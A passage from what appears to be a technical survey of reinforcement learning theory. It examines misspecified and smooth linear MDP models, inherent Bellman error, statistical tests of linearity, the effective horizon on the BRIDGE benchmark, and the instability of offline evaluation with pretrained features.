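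The features are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one for each state-action pair at a given level, and the dot product of any two is between −ε and ε. At each level, only one pair lies on the path to the rewarded leaf. Under any policy, this pair has value q, the probability that the policy completes the path from there, and all other pairs have value 0. If the weights are q times this pair's feature vector, the prediction is exactly q for this pair and within ε of 0 for every other pair. The features therefore fit every policy's action-values to within ε.

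The features are the same wherever the reward is, so they do not spare the learner the search through the leaves. To find a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9, it needs on the order of

min{2^H, exp(dε²/16)}

episodes. This becomes exponential in H once ε reaches the order of √(H/d). With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and 100,000 features, the formula gives about 10²⁷ episodes. With 1,000 features it gives about 2, so the theorem imposes no real restriction. Errors of 1/2 or more are not interesting here, because one constant feature fits any value between 0 and 1 to within 1/2.

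When Q* is exactly linear, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm acts optimally in all but d episodes of any deterministic problem. A small error in the features can raise the number of episodes needed for learning from d to exponentially many. This increase can occur even in deterministic problems, whereas the lower bounds for exactly linear Q* depend on randomness.

Du and colleagues stress that the difficulty does not depend on contrived features, since random unit vectors produce it with high probability. That is a fair point, but random features also contain no information about the task. A designer would normally choose features related to the reward, and most tasks give some signal before the learner finds the one correct leaf. The theorem proves that a small worst-case error cannot make up for the absence of such information, but it does not estimate how often practical features are this uninformative.

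The same tree satisfies an approximate version of the linear MDP if one measures the error separately for each next state, since every transition probability lies within ε of a linear formula. This is consistent with the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, because small errors add up over next states in total variation distance. At a level with a million states, an error of 0.01 in each entry can add up to a total variation distance of 5,000.

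Features that represent only the optimal policy are even less useful. Du and colleagues constructed problems where the best action always has the largest score ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩ by a clear margin. Reinforcement learning still takes on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes, even though supervised learning could find such a rule quickly from examples of optimal behaviour.

### Accepting a loss of ε√d

The lower bound requires the learner to come within a constant of optimal even when ε√d is larger than that constant. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) examines what a learner can achieve if it accepts a larger loss. The paper begins with a noiseless bandit in which k actions have rewards within ε of a linear function of d features.

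For some feature sets, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

½ exp( (d − 1)ε² / (8δ²) )

queries, provided there are enough actions. With 1,001 features and δ = 2ε, this is about 2 × 10¹³. But if the learner settles for a loss slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)), or about 92ε here, it needs at most 4d log log d + 16 queries, or about 7,800, for any set of features and any number of actions.

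The factor √d comes from a choice of which actions to test. Let ρ(a) be the share of the total weight on action a, with feature vector a, and let G = Σ ρ(a) aaᵀ. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 guarantees weights for which bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every action b. Lattimore and colleagues use weights that allow 2d instead of d, because these put positive weight on far fewer actions. If Δ_a is the nonlinear part of the reward of a, the error in the least-squares prediction at b is

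Σ ρ(a) Δ_a bᵀG⁻¹a ≤ ε √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d).

The nonlinear part at b itself adds at most ε. The learner compares its chosen action with the best one, and both predictions may be wrong, so the total doubles.

In ordinary supervised learning, the average squared error after n samples is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the ε², because the error is averaged over the same distribution that produced the data. A reinforcement learner instead chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so it may pick the action where the prediction is worst.

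For discounted problems with a generative model, Lattimore and colleagues extend the idea to approximate policy iteration. If the features fit every policy's values to within ε, the policy's loss is of order

ε√d / (1 − γ)²,

after about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples. With d = 100 and an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 100 steps, the loss is about 10⁵ε. Values can be as large as 100, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 10⁻³.

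This result is consistent with the exponential lower bound. Ignoring factors of the horizon, a loss of order ε√d is small when ε is well below 1/√d, so the learner can find a good policy. The lower bound applies when ε exceeds √(H/d), where the learner may need exponentially many samples to get within 1/2 of optimal.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, compared the lower bound with earlier positive results based on the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of actions a learner can try before the values of all others become predictable, and it is about d for linear functions. Du and colleagues credit both this reply and the one by Lattimore and colleagues with extending the lower bound to bandits and giving upper bounds with the same dependence on ε and d. Of the two, only the reply by Lattimore and colleagues covered reinforcement learning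 with a generative model.

*Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that better-placed features can remove the factor √d in problems with known core states, which supply the core vectors described earlier. Only the optimal state values V* then have to be nearly linear. If the largest error in their linear approximation is ε, the planner's loss is at most 20γε/(1 − γ)², plus an error that further sampling reduces. The number of features affects the amount of computation but not this loss. However, finding the core states generally requires checking every state's features, and for some feature maps every state is a core state.

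### Inherent Bellman error

A third measure, the inherent Bellman error I, suits value iteration better than ζ or ε. It is the largest distance, over a bounded set of weights, between the one-step backup of a linear function and the nearest linear function. Under linear Bellman completeness, I = 0.

In the chain of 10,000 positions from the previous section, for example, backups are exactly linear with three features. Adding an irregular amount of up to 0.001 to each reward raises I to at most 0.001. But a linear MDP with three features would have a ζ of at least 1/2 for the same chain, so the guarantee for LSVI-UCB would be useless.

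For online learning, the loss grows in proportion to I. When rewards total at most 1 per episode, Zanette and colleagues' regret bound for ELEANOR is about Hd√K + H√d × I × K. The average loss per episode is therefore at most about H√d × I in the long run, with the same factor √d as in the bandit problem. For the irregular chain, where total rewards can be close to 100, this is 100 × √3 × 0.001, or about 0.17. The guarantee does not cover how much computation ELEANOR needs.

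Offline learning is more sensitive. If the dataset covers the entire state space well, the loss of ordinary value iteration is still proportional to I. But data usually come from people or programs that behave sensibly, and a driving dataset contains few examples of cars going over cliffs. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed only that the data cover the average feature vectors of some comparison policy. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose loss relative to that policy is at most

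C × poly(d,H) × (√I + 1/√n),

where n is the number of transitions in the dataset and C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. Even for I = 0, this was the first guarantee with such limited coverage.

The loss can grow with the square root of the inherent Bellman error, so an error of 10⁻⁴ can cause a loss on the order of 10⁻², and halving the loss requires an error four times smaller. No algorithm can improve on this scaling in general. Golowich and Moitra proved this with two features, two steps and four actions, so the limit does not depend on large d or H.

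A simplified version of the example has two actions in each state at the second step. In one state, their feature vectors are (1, 0.995) and (−1, 1.005). In another, they are (1, 1.005) and (−1, 0.995). The reward is linear with weights (w, 1), where w is either 1 or −1. Every feature vector in the data for this step is a multiple of (0, 1), so the data determine the second weight but not w. A learner that maximises the known part of the reward chooses the action whose second feature is 1.005. It gains 0.005 over the average but may lose 1 if w has the wrong sign. The comparison policy chooses each action with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of exactly 1 for either value of w.

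Random choice is right when the known parts differ by about I, but when they differ by √I, ignoring the difference causes a loss of about √I. The lower bound adds about 1/√I intermediate states, each differing from the next by about I. A policy must change from random to greedy across these states, so the action probabilities must differ by about √I between at least one pair of neighbouring states. The unknown weight can turn that difference into a loss of the same size.

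Golowich and Moitra's algorithm makes this change gradual by adding random noise, proportional to √I, to the weights that determine its actions. An online learner avoids the problem by trying both actions and observing w. The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal, so it remains open whether the loss can be proportional to I when the data cover an optimal policy.

### Smoothness instead of linearity

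In all of these results, the features and their error are fixed in advance. In a continuous space, a learner can reduce the error by adding features if the relevant functions are smooth.

Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, argue that theorists should start by assuming smoothness. They consider parametric models, in which they include linear MDPs and the linear quadratic regulator, unreasonable for continuous problems in general. The regulator is strictly parametric, but a linear MDP is parametric only in the sense that d weights determine each value function, since μ_h can have infinitely many unknowns. Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, add the related objection that the same linear formula must hold over the entire state-action space.

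The Lipschitz MDP is the most general of the common alternatives. It assumes that a small change in the state or action causes only a small change in the reward and the next-state distribution. This covers many physical systems, but learning is very slow. If states and actions together have p dimensions, the regret of any algorithm can be as large as about 2^H K^{(p+1)/(p+2)}. For a linear MDP or the regulator, the exponent of K is 1/2 regardless of p.

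Several classes of MDP lie between these extremes. They use a parameter ν for smoothness, where for whole numbers a function has smoothness ν if its derivatives up to order ν are bounded. (The first of the two papers by Maran and colleagues counts from zero, so its ν is one lower.)

| Class | What must be smooth | Worst-case regret in H |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly smooth | The backup of every smooth function | Exponential |
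| Mildly smooth | The backup of every bounded function | Polynomial |
| Strongly smooth | The reward and the probability of each next state, as functions of s and a | Polynomial |
| Kernelised | The same functions, which must also belong to the space of a known kernel | Polynomial |

For a fixed ν, each class contains the one below it, and weakly smooth MDPs with ν = 1 include Lipschitz MDPs. A kernelised MDP is in effect a linear MDP with infinitely many features. The most common kernel is the Matérn kernel, whose parameter sets how smooth the functions are. Strongly smooth MDPs also include every linear MDP whose feature map is smooth, even if the learner does not know that map.

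### From approximation error to regret

Suppose we divide the p-dimensional state-action space into cells with sides of length 1/m and fit a polynomial in each cell. The number of features d is of order m^p, and the error in a function of smoothness ν is of order m^{−ν}. Polynomials of degree m over the whole space give a similar trade-off. A larger m reduces the misspecification but adds weights to learn.

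The best compromise depends on how much an algorithm magnifies misspecification. The table gives the regret bounds with H and logarithms omitted.

| Algorithm | Regret | Best m | Exponent of K | Informative if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre-LSVI | d^{3/2}√K + d m^{−ν}K | K^{1/(2ν+p)} | (ν + 2p)/(2ν + p) | p < ν |
| Legendre-Eleanor | d√K + √d m^{−ν}K | K^{1/(2ν+p)} | (ν + 3p/2)/(2ν + p) | p < 2ν |
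| CINDERELLA | d√K + m^{−ν}K | K^{1/(2ν+2p)} | (ν + 2p)/(2ν + 2p) | always |

We get the last exponent by substituting d = m^p and choosing m so that the terms m^p√K and m^{−ν}K are equal. The other two rows follow in the same way.

Maran, Metelli and colleagues run LSVI-UCB and ELEANOR on features made of orthogonal Legendre polynomials, and call the resulting algorithms Legendre-LSVI and Legendre-Eleanor. Legendre-LSVI runs in polynomial time but requires the MDP to be strongly smooth. Legendre-Eleanor also covers weakly smooth MDPs, but it is computationally intractable and its regret bound is exponential in H.

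In the second paper, CINDERELLA reduces the effect of misspecification by treating regions of the state-action space separately. Maran and colleagues call an MDP locally linearisable if this space splits into known regions and the backup of any function that is linear within each region is again nearly linear within each region. Each region has its own weights. ELEANOR could handle N such regions by giving each one its own copy of the features, but the misspecification term would grow as √N. CINDERELLA runs a separate regression in each region and bounds the uncertainty of each one separately, which removes that dependence on N. Every mildly smooth MDP can be made locally linearisable by using Taylor polynomials in small cells. Like ELEANOR, CINDERELLA is computationally inefficient.

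The following table shows the formulas' values for a pendulum, with an angle, a speed and a torque (p = 3), and for a robot arm with six of each (p = 18). The last column gives the number of episodes after which the main term of CINDERELLA's bound falls below the largest possible regret when H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| p | ν | Legendre-LSVI | Legendre-Eleanor | CINDERELLA | Episodes |
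|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | uninformative | uninformative | 0.875 | 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 4 | 0.909 | 0.773 | 0.714 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 12 | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.600 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 18 | 4 | uninformative | uninformative | 0.909 | 10⁵⁶ |

The exponent determines how quickly extra data help. In a linear MDP, halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes. With CINDERELLA, it takes 2^{2+2p/ν} times as many. For ν = 4, this factor is about 11 for the pendulum and 2,048 for the arm.

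More smoothness lowers the exponent, but each cell then needs a higher-degree polynomial. For the pendulum, the number of terms rises from 20 with ν = 4 to 364 with ν = 12, which cancels most of the gain in the last column. Even for infinitely smooth problems, the bound for CINDERELLA is about H log(K)^p √K + H². For the arm after a million episodes, log(K)^p alone is about 10²⁰. A similar factor appears in lower bounds for bandits with a Gaussian kernel, so it is not merely a weakness of the algorithm.

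Algorithms for Lipschitz MDPs have a smaller exponent of K than CINDERELLA when ν is below 2, but their regret is exponential in H. For kernelised MDPs, the KOVI algorithm has the same exponent as Legendre-Eleanor. Vakili and Olkhovskaya announced a smaller exponent, (ν + p)/(2ν + p), which would be 0.636 for the pendulum with ν = 4. Maran, Metelli and colleagues cited this result as proved, but Maran and colleagues report in *Local Linearity* that they could not verify it and describe a possible problem in the proof.

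Maran, Metelli and colleagues also ran a small experiment on two modified linear quadratic regulators in which a nonlinear function keeps the state within a fixed ball. Over 500 episodes and five random seeds, LSVI-UCB learned good policies with Legendre polynomials of degree 3 or 4 but hardly learned with ordinary polynomials of the same degree. Both sets of features span the same functions, so misspecification cannot explain the difference. The ridge penalty and the bonus depend on how features are scaled and correlated, so two feature maps with the same span can perform very differently.

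### The need for smooth noise

Polynomial dependence on H relies on mild smoothness, which requires noisy transitions. Under mild smoothness, the backup of a function must be smooth even if the function has a jump, and only a smoothly random next state can smooth out the jump. In a noiseless pendulum, a jump in the next-state value function remains a jump in the backup, so the pendulum is at best weakly smooth.

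With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the derivatives of order ν scale as 1/σ^ν, so the theorem for CINDERELLA requires cells with sides no longer than about σ. The number of cells then grows at least as 1/σ^p. The number of features that a linear MDP needs for Gaussian noise grows in the same way. With smoothness, the learner knows which features to use, but it still needs very many of them when there are many dimensions and little noise.

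Inventory control falls outside the mildly smooth class for a similar reason. If the stock is x, the order is a and the demand is ξ, the next stock is max(x + a − ξ, 0). When demand comes in whole units, the next stock takes only a few possible values, so the noise does not smooth the backup. For such problems, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, instead assume that the learner knows the reward function and the stock update rule, and that orders do not affect demand. The learner can then use each observed sequence of demands to compute how any other ordering policy would have performed.

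The algorithm LSVI-PE fits linear values to these data and always takes the action with the highest estimated value, without an exploration bonus. The stock can be continuous, and the regret is polynomial in the number of features, the number of demand levels and H. The analysis still requires a condition on how the linear features behave under backups. If the learner does not know the reward function or the update rule, an algorithm that never explores can have regret proportional to K.

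## What benchmark problems show about linear structure

The evidence so far that exact linear structure is rare consists of theorems and small worked examples. The assumption is harder to check on the games and simulated robots that researchers use to compare algorithms, because nobody can write down the transition matrix for most of them. Few studies have tried to check the assumption on these problems, and most of the evidence is indirect.

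### A statistical test of the linear MDP hypothesis

*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. Its test uses data from a single long run under a fixed policy and stops when the data contradict a hypothesis about the transitions. In one application, the null hypothesis is that the transitions are linear in a given feature map φ, with the usual bound on the size of μ and no restriction on the rewards.

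Let N_x be the number of visits so far to a state-action pair x, and let P̂(· | x) be the observed frequencies of the pairs that followed it. The test statistic is

L = min_P Σ_x N_x KL( P̂(· | x), P(· | x) ),

where the minimum is over all linear models P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the observed frequency of an outcome and its probability under the model. L is therefore the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the observed frequencies than under the best linear model.

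Observed frequencies fit the data at least as well as any model does, including the true one. The test therefore rejects only when L reaches

log(1/α) + (m − 1) Σ_x log( e(1 + N_x/(m − 1)) ),

where m is the number of state-action pairs. With this threshold, the probability of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, however long the run. If the hypothesis is false, the test eventually rejects it. For small α this takes about log(1/α)/D steps, where D is the average divergence per step between the true transitions and the nearest linear model, and no test with the same guarantee can be faster in that limit.

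Sethi and colleagues applied the test to Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They divided position and velocity into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 states and, with three actions, 192 state-action pairs. The policy chose actions uniformly at random for up to 100,000 steps, and α was 0.01. They tried maps with three, five and seven features. The statistic grew steadily in all three cases, and they report that the test rejected linearity each time, soonest with three features.

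The departure from linearity must have been large. With 192 pairs, the threshold is at least 36,700. Reaching it within 100,000 steps requires a typical transition to be at least 1.4 times as likely under the observed frequencies as under the best linear model.

However, the features suited this task poorly. Sethi and colleagues numbered the state-action pairs from 0 to 191 and used a constant plus several bell curves along that scale, so a pair's features depend on its place in a list and only indirectly on the car's position and velocity. The test rules out these three feature maps but doesn't show whether another small map would pass.

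A simple calculation suggests that none would for this grid. At its top speed of 0.07 per step, the car needs more than three steps to cross a cell 0.225 wide, and its velocity also changes slowly relative to the grid spacing. If the car is more likely to stay than to leave in every cell, the transition matrix for each action has full rank, and an exact linear MDP needs one feature per cell. The original Mountain Car has continuous states and deterministic transitions, so it needs infinitely many features.

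The test would be more useful for an environment with noisy transitions and a plausible candidate for φ. Even then, it could only reject the candidate, because a long run without a rejection could mean either that the features are right or that the departure from linearity is too small to detect yet.

### The argument from video games

Other critics of linear assumptions have used examples. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) describes n states in which every action leaves the state unchanged. A linear MDP needs at least n features to represent them, which is the S/U bound with U = 1. But if the reward in these states is proportional to a single feature, the value is too, so the example counts against linear transitions but not against linear values.

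Malik and colleagues also state that there is "no evidence" that linearity assumptions hold even in simple game benchmarks. They cite Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, and point out that the best methods use neural networks to play it. However, they did not estimate the rank of any game's transitions or try to fit a linear function to its values. The success of neural networks suggests only that raw pixels are poor linear features. It does not show whether linearity holds with other features, because the last layer of a typical value network is a linear function of the features computed by the earlier layers.

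Malik and colleagues propose the effective planning window as an alternative to linearity. It applies to games that give a reward of 1 for reaching the end without failing and 0 otherwise. A state is safe if some policy in the chosen class is certain to win from it. The window is a number C such that, if the player has not failed yet, the state C steps earlier was safe. In Pong, for example, the paddle may be too far away to reach the ball now, even though it could have reached it if it had started moving a little earlier. They estimate by playing the game that C is at most 15, while an episode lasts at least 200 steps.

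Their algorithm learns a rule for one step at a time. At step t it plays the rules learned so far, then acts at random and records whether the game is lost C + 1 steps later. It then chooses the policy parameters that make the losing action sequences least likely. For a policy with k parameters, the total number of episodes is of order

H³ A^{2C+2} k / ε².

The transitions can be random and highly nonlinear, and the policy can be a neural network. But the exponent is still large, so with three actions, C = 15 and H = 200, the bound exceeds 10²² episodes even for k = 1 and ε = 1. This is far below the roughly 10⁹⁵ possible action sequences, but it does not explain how programs learn Pong in practice.

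The result is also purely statistical. Each step requires an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that finds the exact minimum of a loss over all policy parameters. Finding that minimum may be intractable for a neural network in the worst case, although Malik and colleagues expect gradient descent to do well enough.

Their treatment of Pong also has a gap. They show that 15 steps are enough to reach the ball and hit it back, but the reward they define also requires the ball to have passed the opponent by the last step. A player who can return every ball but has only a few steps left may be unable to win, so the state is not safe in their sense.

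Malik and colleagues support their case with a lower bound for a game whose optimal state values V* are a combination of two ReLU units. A ReLU unit is a basic nonlinear building block of neural networks that outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. Although the game's best policy has a simple linear form, finding a policy within 1/4 of optimal with probability 3/4 takes at least on the order of min{A^H, 2^d} episodes.

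The proof adapts the binary tree of Du and colleagues, where a linear function predicts 1 on the path to the reward and nearly 0 elsewhere. A ReLU can cut the small errors to exactly 0, which gives the values a simple, exact formula. The learner still gets no information from this formula about where the reward is. This shows that a slight nonlinearity in V* can make learning exponentially hard, but it doesn't show that Pong or any other real game contains such a tree. Linear Q* alone also permits exponentially hard problems, so the result is as much about assumptions on optimal values in general as about linearity.

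### Bounds against results on 155 benchmark problems

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduced BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of the Procgen video game benchmark and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. For each MDP, a program explored every reachable state, up to tens of millions of them, and stored the full table of transitions and rewards. With these tables, Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate bounds that are normally unknown for real benchmarks.

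They then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each of the 155 problems. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 and DQN in 117. The table compares the steps these algorithms needed with five theoretical bounds. Correlations are rank correlations over the problems the algorithm solved, so 1 means the bound orders them perfectly by difficulty. The error factor is the median ratio between the bound and PPO's actual number of steps, with the larger divided by the smaller. The last column is the share of all 155 problems for which the best cut-off on the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds.

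| Bound on steps | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Error factor, PPO | Success predicted, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about HA^H/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Random visits to every pair | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window, H²A^W | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10⁵ | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon, H²A^E | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

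Always predicting success would be right for 61% of the problems, so the worst-case bound adds almost nothing. The bound SAH for optimistic exploration is close in absolute terms but barely distinguishes harder problems from easier ones. The planning window W in this comparison is the number of steps ahead that a planner must look if it ignores all later rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues substituted this definition for the one by Malik and colleagues, which requires every run to be optimal or to end early in failure, after finding that this requirement does not really hold in any BRIDGE problem.

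None of the five bounds in the study is for linear MDPs. The transitions in BRIDGE are deterministic, so an exact linear MDP needs a feature for each distinct next state, which means almost every state. With d close to S, the minimax rate becomes informative after about H²S² steps. That number would rank the problems much as SAH does, so its correlation with PPO would probably also be low. A bound with far fewer, approximate features might correlate better, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not calculate one.

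### Why the effective horizon does better

The idea of the effective horizon came from an unexpected pattern in the data. In 104 of the 155 problems, it is optimal to always choose the action with the highest action-value under the uniformly random policy. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 problems but in only 15 of the other 51.

A simple algorithm, GORP (greedy over random policy), exploits this pattern. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions m times, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes H²A^k m steps of interaction, which equals H²A^E if

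E = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon E is the smallest such value for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half of the time.

If only one action sequence earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and E is about as large as H. If every correct action earns a reward, E is close to 1. E stays small even if all those rewards are delayed until the end, but the planning window W then grows to H. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, E is at most 10.2, which gives about 2 × 10⁸ steps instead of the worst case of 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

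Bounds such as SAH do not depend on which actions the environment rewards, and neither does the regret bound for LSVI-UCB, provided the rewards stay linear in the features. They therefore cannot explain the effect of reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid problems and compared the predicted and actual changes in the number of steps needed to learn. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 with the effective horizon and 0.20 with the planning window. For DQN, the planning window was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon.

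The comparison favours the effective horizon because Laidlaw and colleagues devised it after noticing the pattern in the same 155 problems. The problems are also shorter than usual, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and in most Atari games each action lasts 30 frames, or half a second. On seven full-length Atari games, where nobody can compute E, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also does not account for generalisation. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, a learner can memorise one good sequence of actions, so it needs no features.

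### Random transitions and regression

Memorising actions fails when transitions are random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds "sticky actions" to the BRIDGE problems, which give the environment a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. In more than half of the modified problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earns at least 95% of the best possible return.

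Their algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with regression. It plays the rules it has learned for earlier steps and then acts at random. From these episodes it fits the random policy's values, improves them with k − 1 rounds of value iteration, and fixes a greedy rule for the current step. With neural networks for the regressions, SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 problems, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. The rank correlation between the steps needed by SQIRL and by PPO was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. When PPO and DQN both failed, SQIRL always failed too. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and the number of episodes separately for each problem, so the results are better evidence about why deep reinforcement learning works than about SQIRL's practical value.

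SQIRL needs much less structure than LSVI-UCB. It has to fit the values of one policy and a few backups of them, while LSVI-UCB has to fit the backup of every function that its bonuses might produce. The regressions can use linear functions, neural networks or any other class of limited complexity. For linear MDPs in which the total reward is at most 1, Laidlaw and colleagues compare

H²d²/ε² steps for deliberate exploration with kH³dA^E/ε steps for SQIRL,

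ignoring constants and logarithms. Here E is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference between the best and second-best actions in any state, according to the values that SQIRL estimates.

On the 100 by 100 grid, with d = 10,000, H = 100, five actions and ε = 0.1, SQIRL has the smaller bound if E is below about 4.3. With k = 1, this requires the best action to lead by at least 0.07 in every state. That is hard to satisfy on a large grid because a random walk rarely reaches a distant goal, whichever way it first moves.

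The same pattern appears in the training of language models. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats a maths answer as an episode in which each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) and only a correct final answer earns a reward. It proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal. The random policy's value for an action is the chance that random tokens after it complete a correct answer. This chance is positive exactly when a correct completion exists, so while a correct answer is still possible, the greedy policy picks a token that keeps it possible. Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a similar result for deterministic problems with a goal.

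The theorem does not cover how precisely one must estimate these values. Random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so a learner starting from scratch would face a very long effective horizon. The practical method of He and colleagues starts from a pretrained language model. On three sets of competition problems, it raised the rate of correct first attempts by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. They did not measure effective horizons, so their work extends the effective-horizon idea without testing its predictions.

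### Linear regression on features from trained networks

If neural networks learn good features, linear methods might work once those features are fixed. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They trained a network on each task with DQN or a similar algorithm, then used the final policy as the target policy and the last hidden layer of the value network as the features. Since the network's value estimate is a linear function of that layer, the target policy's values should be close to linear in the features.

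The learner then had to estimate the target policy's value from a fixed dataset. Every dataset contained a million transitions from the target policy itself, which is unusually favourable to the learner, and most also contained transitions from random or weaker policies. Wang and colleagues used two linear methods. One was fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly regresses the reward plus the discounted estimate of the next value. The other was Bradtke and Barto's least-squares temporal difference learning. They chose the best regularisation for both methods in hindsight.

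More data made the estimates worse. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the second method for two simulated walking robots.

| Data | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random transitions | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |
| Average value to estimate | 321 | 337 |

Fitted Q-iteration could do much worse. For each task, Wang and colleagues combined the target policy's data with data from each of four weaker policies. In 19 of the 24 cases, the error was larger than the difference in value between the target and the weaker policy, so the estimate could not be used to reliably determine which was better. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine cases.

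Errors of that size arise when each round of regression magnifies the previous round's error. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and linear in any feature. The data contain only transitions from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 2, after which the episode ends. If the current weight is w and the discount factor is 0.99, the regression label is 0.99 × 2w, so the new weight is 1.98w. An initial error of 0.01 grows to about 9 in ten rounds. If the data included equally many transitions out of the second state, which have label 0, the new weight would be about 0.4w and the error would shrink toward zero.

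Data from the target policy are usually safe because the next states resemble those already in the data. Random transitions add states from which the target policy would move to states that the data hardly cover. Wang and colleagues prove that errors stay bounded if the features are complete for the target policy and the data cover every feature direction. Completeness means that the policy's Bellman backup of any linear function is also linear. Without it, their guarantee allows the next-step features to be only slightly larger than those in the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, their average squared size can be at most 2% greater in any direction.

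In a linear MDP, the features are complete for every policy. The experiments therefore suggest, but do not prove, that standard training produces features that fit one policy's values without making the environment close to linear. The data may hardly vary along some directions in a network's last layer, which can make estimates along them unstable even if the features are complete. An imperfect linear fit also gets worse when the data include more kinds of states, although this alone would not explain errors several times larger than the values themselves. Random cosine features, which do not come from a trained network, showed the same deterioration.

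All of this concerns evaluating a fixed policy from fixed data. An online learner can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. For example, LSVI-UCB learned two small control problems online using the fixed Legendre polynomial features of Maran, Metelli and colleagues.

### What a defence of the model can answer

Theorists can reply that the linear MDP is meant to isolate the problems of exploration and generalisation, not to predict how PPO will perform on Atari. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' description of most reinforcement learning theory as a search for algorithms that do well in the worst case.

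The reply is a good answer to the low correlations in BRIDGE, because a bound that holds for every MDP of a given size can be correct without predicting performance or distinguishing easy MDPs from hard ones. It also answers much of the complaint about Pong, since a model can help explain how exploration works without describing any particular game.

It does not account for the results on Mountain Car or on pretrained features. To be useful on a real task, a linear method's guarantee must hold for the features being used, and in those experiments the features failed a direct test or gave unstable estimates. It also does not explain why learners that explore at random succeed so often. Deliberate exploration may matter most in the 51 BRIDGE problems where acting greedily on the random policy's values is not optimal. PPO failed in 36 of them.

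## Learning features that make transitions approximately linear

Wang and colleagues tested pretrained networks that had learned to predict values, and the networks' features did not behave like those of a linear MDP. A network can instead learn features that make the transitions nearly linear. This approach depends on whether the network can represent a φ that comes close to satisfying the assumption, and on how much data and computation it takes to find one. Theorists study this problem in the low-rank MDP, where the learner does not know φ.

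### What changes when the features are unknown

No learner can search over every possible feature map, so it is given a set Θ of candidate pairs (φ, μ) that is assumed to contain the true pair. This assumption is called realisability. The amount of data needed grows with log|Θ|, which is at most about 2 × 10⁷ for a network with a million 32-bit parameters.

Finding the weights of a value function is a least-squares problem with a single minimum when φ is known. If φ and μ must both be learned, the prediction is a product of two unknowns, so the fitting problem is not convex and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. For example, if φ and μ are single numbers whose product should be 2, the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both fit perfectly, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25.

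Unknown features also complicate exploration. The bonus in LSVI-UCB depends on which feature directions the data cover, and that coverage changes whenever the learner revises φ. If φ is known, the learner can predict the effect of an untried action from its feature vector. Otherwise it has to try the action to find that vector, so the bounds for low-rank MDPs include the number of actions A, which is absent from the regret bound for LSVI-UCB.

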